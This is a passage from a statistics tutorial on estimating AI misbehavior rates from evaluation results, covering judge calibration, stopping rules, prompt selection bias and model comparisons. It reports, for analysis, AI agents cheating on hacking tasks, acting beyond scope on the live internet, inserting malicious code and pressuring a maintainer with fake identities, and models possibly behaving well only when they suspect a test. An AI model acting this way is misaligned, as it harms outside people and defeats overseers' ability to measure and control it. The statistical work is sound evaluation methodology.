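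When a behavior is rare, a random sample of runs contains few events, so the tester has to collect or create known events to calibrate the judge. The calibration set then contains a much larger share of events than the test does. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in this case, as long as the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the run contains an event.

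Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when that condition fails, particularly when testers reuse one calibration for several models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator of the correction. In one experiment, the language model Mistral Large judged whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and the confidence interval for the second included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies every error in the numerator by about eleven. In one of the comparisons, a shared calibration produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

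These results support calibrating the judge on the model under test. A judge trained to detect an older model's lies may miss a newer model's subtler ones, and the correction would then make a low flag rate look more trustworthy than it is.

Clustering and judge errors can also occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as a judge to count how often pairs of reviews of the same scientific paper raise similar points. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions around the measured ones, applied the correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. The procedure is easy to copy for misbehavior tests with many scenarios, but like the bootstrap, it understates uncertainty when a count is zero. If the judge raised no false alarms during calibration, every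 draw gives a specificity of 100%, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about false alarms.

### Stopping at the third event

Some testers run a model until they have seen enough misbehavior. If they planned to stop at the third event and it came on trial 40, the result is still 3 events in 40 trials, but the number of trials is random instead of the number of events. Because the last trial is always an event under this rule, the observed share overstates the true rate, on average by about 50% when the behavior is rare. Leaving out the last trial removes this bias and gives an estimate of 2 in 39, or 5.1%.

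The upper limit changes too. In the fixed design, the results that speak against a high rate are 3 or fewer events in 40 trials. Under the stopping rule, they are the cases in which the third event took 40 trials or more, meaning that the first 39 trials contained at most two events:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{39}{k}U^k(1-U)^{39-k}=0.025$$

The upper limit is 17.3%, compared with 20.4% for the Clopper-Pearson interval. The lower limit stays at 1.6%, because the third event arrives by trial 40 if and only if the first 40 trials contain at least three events. A reader who doesn't know about the stopping rule and uses the Clopper-Pearson interval gets a slightly higher upper limit than necessary, which does no harm in a safety test.

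Stopping when the result looks good raises the chance of a false certification. Suppose a tester works through the previous section's five plans for showing that a rate is below 10%, adding trials to reach the next plan whenever the model fails one. A model with a true rate of 10% then has an 11.5% chance of being certified at some point, compared with at most 5% under a single plan.

### Intervals that survive constant checking

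A tester who wants to look at the results after every trial needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the inner workings of models, gives a simple construction. It divides the 5% error allowance among the trials, giving trial n a share proportional to 1/n². This is easy to prove correct, but it makes the intervals much wider than necessary in short tests. After 3 events in 40 trials, the interval is 0% to 45.5%.

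*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a guarantee that all the intervals in the series contain the true rate is equivalent to a guarantee for the interval at whatever point the tester chooses to stop. The first guarantee implies the second because an interval that is wrong at the stopping point is wrong at some point in the series. The second implies the first because it must hold even for the worst possible stopping rule, which is to stop at the first interval that misses the true rate. If that rule fails at most 5% of the time, the whole series contains a miss at most 5% of the time.

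Betting gives narrower intervals. For each candidate rate p, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every trial at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. If the gambler expects an event with probability q, an event multiplies the money by q/p, and a clean trial multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true rate, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval contains every candidate rate against which the gambler never reached 20 dollars.

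A simple strategy is to set q to (events so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2). After 3 events in 40 trials, the gambler has 6.6 dollars against a candidate of 25% and 49 dollars against 30%. The gambler has less than 20 dollars only against candidates from 0.5% to 27.8%. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on a fixed pool of questions, uses the same principle with more elaborate bets.

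With this betting strategy, the tester can stop at any time or continue after an event without losing the guarantee, but must accept a wider interval or run more trials. A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance needs 29 clean trials to put a one-sided upper bound below 10%. With the betting strategy, the bound first falls below 10% after 69 clean trials, though better bets would reduce the difference.

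The method suits tests in which each run is expensive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop questioning a model once the estimate is accurate enough, and uses earlier results to choose the questions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to repeated responses to one prompt, and stops when the interval lies entirely below or above the tolerated rate of violations. The trials must still be independent given the prompt. Checking ten runs of a single scenario one by one doesn't make them more informative about other scenarios.

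### The best of twenty prompts

Testers often try many prompts and report the one that produced the most misbehavior. Suppose there are 20 prompts, each with a true rate of 2%, and the tester runs each one 40 times. A given prompt has a 4.6% chance of showing 3 or more events, so the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-0.0457)^{20}\approx 0.61$$

The tester will therefore find a result of at least 3 in 40 in 61% of such searches, although none of the prompts is worse than the others. The Wilson interval for 3 events starts at 2.6%, above the true rate of 2%, so the interval for the reported prompt misses the true rate in those same 61%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 events contains 2%. It misses only when the reported prompt has 4 or more events, which happens in 15% of searches, three times its nominal error rate.

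One remedy is to widen every interval so that all 20 contain their true rates in at least 95% of searches. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 gives each prompt a 99.75% interval, and the Clopper-Pearson version for 3 in 40 runs from 0.5% to 28.3%. This needs no new trials, but the tester must know how many prompts there were and disclose the number, or readers can't make the correction themselves.

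Fresh trials are the better remedy when the tester can run them. The tester uses the first 40 runs of each prompt only to choose a prompt, then runs that prompt 40 more times and calculates the interval from the new runs alone. The luck that made the prompt win does not affect the new runs, so their count follows the ordinary binomial model. If the true rate is 2%, the Wilson interval from these runs misses it only 4.6% of the time, instead of 61%. Pooling old and new runs would bring the bias back. A prompt that won with 3 events would average 3.8 events in 80 runs, or 4.75%, more than twice its true rate of 2%.

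The search is still useful if the prompts' true rates differ. Suppose 19 prompts have a true rate of 2% and one has a rate of 15%. The 15% prompt will show 3 or more events 95% of the time, and on average 0.87 of the others will do so by chance. Running each prompt that reached 3 events another 40 times would add few runs and would identify nearly all of those that got there by chance.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate selection from measurement. They inserted the internal representation of a concept into a model's processing of a text and asked the model to locate the change. They chose the strength of the change and the layer of the network on calibration data, kept the 300 concepts that the model located best, and measured the final accuracy on candidate words not used in the selection. They note as a limitation that this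 accuracy applies to the concepts that survived the screening. Similarly, fresh trials on the worst of 20 prompts give an unbiased estimate of the rate for that prompt, but provide little information about the average prompt.

The new trials also have to differ from the earlier ones in whatever the claim generalizes over, such as questions or scenarios. Qiu at first separated pilot data from test data by template, and later noticed that templates of different difficulty came from the same original questions. Between 28 and 37 of the roughly 35 questions behind the pilot also appeared in the test data. This overlap made no difference to single-attempt scores, but it made the correction for 16 attempts look better than a clean split supported. If a tester picks a prompt because it did well in four scenarios, and wants to make a claim about scenarios in general, the confirming runs need scenarios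 that were not used in the search.

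## Published misbehavior rates with their intervals

Testing bodies often publish misbehavior rates as bare percentages, and readers then compare them as if they were exact. A reader who knows or can work out the counts can calculate an interval, which shows the range of rates the data support. This section uses 95% Wilson intervals, except that the upper limits for zero events come from the Clopper-Pearson formula.

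### Cheating in 475 runs per model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked five models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. Another language model read each run and flagged any cheating.

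AISI shows the rates only in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists all five rates but gives only one count, 67 cheating runs in 475 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that every model had 475 runs. The other four counts in the table are calculated from the rates. One run in 475 is 0.21%, so each percentage, rounded to one decimal place, matches only one count.

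| Model (developer) | Events / trials | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 67 / 475 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 60 / 475 | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 54 / 475 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 43 / 475 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 37 / 475 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

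Each interval is five to six percentage points wide, and the highest and lowest rates differ by only 6.3 points. The data therefore support the claim that each of these models cheats in between a twentieth and a sixth of such runs, but they give little support for ranking the models in this exact order. The intervals also don't account for the monitor's errors. UK AISI tuned the monitor to reduce false alarms and describes the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

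Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes only two of the five rates, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Their intervals overlap between 9.9% and 10.6%. Overlap alone does not justify concluding that the two models might cheat equally often, though many readers would.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

Two confidence intervals overlap when the upper limit of the lower one exceeds the lower limit of the higher one. For both true rates to lie in the overlap, one test must have given an unusually high share of misbehavior and the other an unusually low one. Both happening together is less likely than either alone.

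Under the normal approximation, if two observed shares have the same standard error, SE, each 95% interval extends 1.96 SE in either direction, so the intervals overlap until the shares are 3.92 SE apart. The variances of two independent shares add up, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × SE and is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 SE. If the shares are between 2.77 and 3.92 SE apart, the difference is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

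When two 95% intervals do not overlap, the evidence for a difference is usually strong. If two shares have the same standard error (SE) and their intervals just touch, the shares are 3.92 SE apart and the two-sided p-value is about 0.006. When the intervals overlap, the tester has to compare the two counts directly.

### Fisher's exact test on 3 in 40 against 0 in 40

Suppose that model A misbehaves in 3 of 40 runs and model B in none of 40. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that both models have the same true rate, so the three events are equally likely to fall in any three of the 80 runs. It then calculates how often such a random allocation would be at least as lopsided as the one observed.

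The probability that all three events fall among model A's runs is

$$\frac{40}{80}\times\frac{39}{79}\times\frac{38}{78}=0.120$$

All three events are just as likely to fall among model B's runs. A tester who had no reason beforehand to expect A to be worse must count both cases, so the two-sided p-value is 0.24. If the two models had the same misbehavior rate, about a quarter of experiments with three events in total would produce a split this uneven.

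In general, let m be the total number of events in both groups, and let the groups have n₁ and n₂ runs. The probability that exactly k events fall in group 1 is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{n_1}{k}\binom{n_2}{m-k}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{m}}$$

The usual two-sided p-value adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one. This calculation doesn't depend on the unknown true rate, so the test works for any rate and any number of runs. But it is conservative, like the Clopper-Pearson interval, because it rejects equality in fewer than 5% of experiments where the rates are equal.

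With 40 runs per model, 5 events against 0 give a p-value of 0.055, and 6 against 0 give 0.026. A comparison of this size will therefore miss many real differences. With 80 runs per model and the same shares as before (7.5% and 0%), the result would be 6 against 0, with a p-value of 0.028.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value of 0.24 does not show that the two models are equally safe. An interval for the difference between their true rates shows how large a gap the data leave open. A common method, named after the statistician Robert Newcombe, builds this interval from the two Wilson intervals. If p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed shares, L₁ and U₁ the Wilson limits for the first model, and L₂ and U₂ those for the second, the limits for the difference are

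$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-L_1)^2+(U_2-\hat p_2)^2}$$

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)+\sqrt{(U_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-L_2)^2}$$

The lower limit describes the case in which the true first rate is lower than measured and the true second rate is higher. The formula squares the two distances, adds them and takes the square root because independent errors combine that way.

The Wilson interval is 2.6% to 19.9% for model A's 3 in 40 and 0% to 8.8% for model B's 0 in 40. The observed difference is 7.5 points. The lower limit for the difference is √(4.9² + 8.8²), or 10.0 points, below that value, and the upper limit is 12.4 points above it, so the interval runs from −2.5 to 19.9 points. Model A's misbehavior rate may be slightly lower than model B's or much higher, and 40 runs of each model are too few to distinguish these cases.

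A short function does both calculations:

```python
from math import hypot
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact

def compare(x1, n1, x2, n2):
    a = binomtest(x1, n1).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
    b = binomtest(x2, n2).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
    p1, p2 = x1 / n1, x2 / n2
    low = (p1 - p2) - hypot(p1 - a.low, b.high - p2)
    high = (p1 - p2) + hypot(a.high - p1, p2 - b.low)
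    p_value = fisher_exact([[x1, n1 - x1], [x2, n2 - x2]])[1]
    return p_value, low, high

print(compare(3, 40, 0, 40))   # about 0.24, -0.025, 0.199
```

The p-value from Fisher's test and the interval can disagree in borderline cases, because the interval does not come from inverting that test. For 5 in 40 against 0 in 40, the p-value is 0.055, but the interval starts at 1.3 percentage points, so it excludes zero. The tester should choose one as the main result before seeing the data.

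### Which cheating rates differ

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, the pair Axios quotes, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.018, although their intervals overlap. The interval for the difference is 1.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Sol therefore probably cheats more often than Mythos Preview on tasks like these, but the difference could be tiny or nearly twice the published gap.

| Comparison | Counts (of 475 each) | Two-sided p-value |
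|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 and 60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 67 and 54 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview | 60 and 37 | 0.018 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview | 67 and 37 | 0.003 |

The data do not establish The Decoder's claim that GPT-5.4 cheats most often. If two models had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol would appear more than half the time.

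Five models make ten pairs, so dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them, as in the search over 20 prompts, gives a threshold of 0.005 for each pair. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is statistically significant at that threshold, but the difference between Sol and Mythos Preview is not. A chi-squared test of whether one common rate could explain all five counts gives a p-value of 0.012. The models' cheating rates therefore probably aren't all the same, although the data don't establish a difference for most individual pairs.

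All these p-values assume independent runs. If the 475 runs were 95 tasks with five attempts each and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task, the p-value for Sol and Mythos Preview would rise to about 0.1. The published percentages do not show how many different tasks the runs covered.

UK AISI claims less than the ranking suggests, concluding only that every model tested attempted to cheat and that cheating shows no clear trend with capability. The counts, which range from 37 to 67, are too high for sampling error to cast doubt on the first conclusion. But with five models and intervals this wide, a modest trend in either direction could go undetected.

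### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had given seven models a simulated network to attack, in a total of 122 runs, with open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

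The binomial model needs trials that each end in yes or no, but a run can contain many actions, so the 19 actions can't be counted as 19 of the 122 runs. Doing so would wrongly give a rate of 15.6%, with an interval of 10.2% to 23.0%. The actions within a run also depend on each other. For example, an agent that has created a fake account to support its code is likely to use it. UK AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one sustained line of activity.

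Counting by run gives 10/122, or 8.2%, with an interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. This rate pools seven models with different numbers of runs, so it would have been higher if Mythos 5 had made up a larger share of the test. According to the report, Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. All 19 actions came from these two models. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with actions were Mythos 5's.

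| Models | Actions | Events / trials | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 17 | 9 / 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 / 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 0 | 0 / 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 19 | 10 / 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

Mythos 5's observed misbehavior rate was 8.5 times Sol's when counted by actions and about 7 times when counted by runs. The two models' intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.020, and the interval for the difference in their rates is 3.0 to 32.5 percentage points. Mythos 5 was probably worse, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

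The five other models showed no misbehavior, but they averaged only about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 33.6%. The incident therefore gives no reason to think any one of them would behave better than Mythos 5.

The interval for the pooled rate is also too narrow. UK AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so some runs influenced others. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, so the probability of an event varied between runs.

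### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI built after the incident to measure how often models attempt such attacks. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The researchers generated 100 scenarios, each a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, with another language model simulating every response from the outside world, and switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

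OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the test's scope in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%. Neither account states how many runs these percentages are based on.

With the extra decimal place, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both figures is 48, with 14 events for Astra and 3 for Sol. Any multiple of 48 also fits, including 480, which is much closer to the 500 runs that the design implies. No whole number of events in 500 runs rounds to 6.3%, so Sol probably had slightly more or fewer scored runs than that.

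| Assumed runs per model | Astra | 95% interval | Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 events | 18.2% to 43.2% | 3 events | 2.1% to 16.8% |
| 480 | 140 events | 25.3% to 33.4% | 30 events | 4.4% to 8.8% |

The conclusion that Astra attacks more often than Sol holds even with the smaller number of runs, where Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.006. How precisely the size of the difference is known depends on the missing denominator. With 480 independent runs, Astra's rate would be known to within about four points. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the 480 runs would carry only as much information as 96, and Astra's interval would be 21.0% to 38.9%.

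Souly and colleagues also conclude that this behavior became progressively more common over OpenAI's recent releases. The evidence is weakest for the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-5.5 was tested on a smaller subset of the scenarios. A model with Sol's rate of 6.3% would produce no attacks in 25 runs about 20% of the time, and none in 50 runs about 4% of the time. Without the number of GPT-5.5 runs, a reader cannot tell whether its zero attacks reflect a lower rate than Sol's.

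### Four in 49 after a clearer instruction

The same work reports full counts for one comparison. The original instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." and reran ten scenarios. Astra carried out the most severe form of attack in 26 of 50 runs without the added sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

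| Condition | Events / trials | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 26 / 50 | 52.0% | 38.5% to 65.2% |
| Added sentence | 4 / 49 | 8.2% | 3.2% to 19.2% |

One sentence clearly produced a large reduction in attacks in these scenarios. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 2 in a million, and the interval for the difference is 26 to 58 percentage points. The runs are clustered, five to a scenario, which weakens the evidence. The difference is 4.7 standard errors from zero if the runs are independent and 3.2 if the correlation within scenarios is 0.3, which still gives a p-value of about 0.001. Both conditions also used the same ten scenarios, so the differences between scenarios partly cancel out.

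The remaining rate is much less certain. The 4 events in 49 runs are compatible with rates of both 3% and 19%, which would call for different precautions.

Souly and colleagues chose the ten scenarios because they had produced the most out-of-scope behavior in early testing. That is why 52% is so far above the overall 29%, and why neither 52% nor 8% estimates how often Astra attacks across the whole test. The added sentence might also reduce the rate by fewer points on the other 90 scenarios, where there are fewer attacks to prevent.

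### Three in 25 against an explicit prohibition

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated continuations of the July incident. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there. After 16 edits that added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

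The observed share is 12%, with an interval of 4.2% to 30.0%. The runs all resumed the same incident under the same conditions, so the binomial model fits, but the interval applies only to that situation. Three events are enough to support the statement by Järviniemi and colleagues that the model "sometimes continues attacking". A claim that the prohibition works about 88% of the time would need many more runs.

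### What a reader cannot compute without the denominator

The same researchers ran the 100-scenario test on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The passage with these results doesn't include the number of runs.

The missing number of runs hardly matters for the high rates, because a gap between 60% and 32% would be significant with as few as 100 independent runs per model. But the meaning of the 0.3% rate depends almost entirely on it. The percentage fits one event in 286 to 400 runs, two in 572 to 800, or three in 858 to 1,200. It does not fit 500 runs, where every possible rate is a multiple of 0.2%.

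| Possible count | 95% interval | Upper limit as a multiple of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 0.06% to 1.9% | about 6 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.10% to 0.9% | about 3 |

If each model had 300 runs, rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 1% for Opus 5 would mean one event and three events. Fisher's test for 1 against 3 gives a p-value of 0.62, so these results would not show that either model is safer. A reader who saw only the percentages would think that Opus 5 attacks three times as often.

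The later report also gives slightly higher rates for the same models, 32% instead of 29% for Astra and 7% instead of 6% for Sol. With 480 runs, the interval around Astra's earlier rate would extend to 33.4%, so the later rate is not evidence that the model or the test changed.

A published 0% is even harder to interpret without the number of runs. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. If each model had 25 runs, Sol would have done so in 12 and Astra in none, and the upper limit for Astra's rate would be 13.7%. With 1,000 runs, it would be 0.4%. Either way, the result applies only to OpenAI's test, since Astra attacked in more than a quarter of runs in AISI's scenarios.

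Even with many trials, a comparison of rare misbehavior rates is hard to interpret without the event counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol 20, the p-value would be about 0.10, and the difference could be due to chance. With 30 and 60 flags, it would be about 0.002. Because both rates are very small, the precision of their ratio depends on the number of flags rather than the number of tasks.

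### What one event can establish

One genuine event is enough to prove that a behavior can occur under the tested conditions, because no number of runs could produce an event if the true rate were zero. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are consistent with this, since their lower limits are above zero whenever the count is at least one. A claim about how often the behavior occurs needs the count, the number of trials, an interval, and some account of which situations the trials represent.

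UK AISI does not estimate how likely the behavior in its incident is elsewhere, because the events were few and the test conditions unusual. But it does claim that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new". Ten runs are ample evidence for that claim, and one run would have been too.

The two kinds of claim also call for different tests. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do something should search for the conditions most likely to bring it out, for example by picking the ten worst of 100 scenarios. The resulting rate is then useless as an estimate for typical use. OpenAI built one of its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates on that set do not represent average traffic.

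A claim that a behavior ever occurs is more sensitive to scoring errors than an estimate of its rate. A few false alarms by the monitor among GPT-5.4's 67 cheating runs would lower its rate only slightly. But if the single event behind Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate were a false alarm, the claim that the model ever attempts such an attack would have no support. A person can check that one run, which is a better use of time than refining the interval.

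In simulated tests, an existence claim can also fail if the model thinks the results of its actions are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, so they prove that it will exceed its authorized scope, but they are weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack a real maintainer. The July incident is only partial evidence that Mythos 5 would knowingly attack real people, since the agent described its targets as simulated.

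Observing zero instances of a behavior does not show that it cannot occur. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. That result puts an upper bound on the rate of sabotage in the tested scenarios, and the bound depends on the number of runs. OpenAI revised its Astra system card six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

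Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in the 100-scenario test, but even a tight upper bound from that test may not hold in real use. With 500 clean, independent runs, the one-sided upper bound would be 0.6%. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. They therefore cannot tell whether the later models attack less because their training improved or because they recognize the test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce 500 clean runs, and so the same 0.6% bound, yet still have a high rate in deployment.
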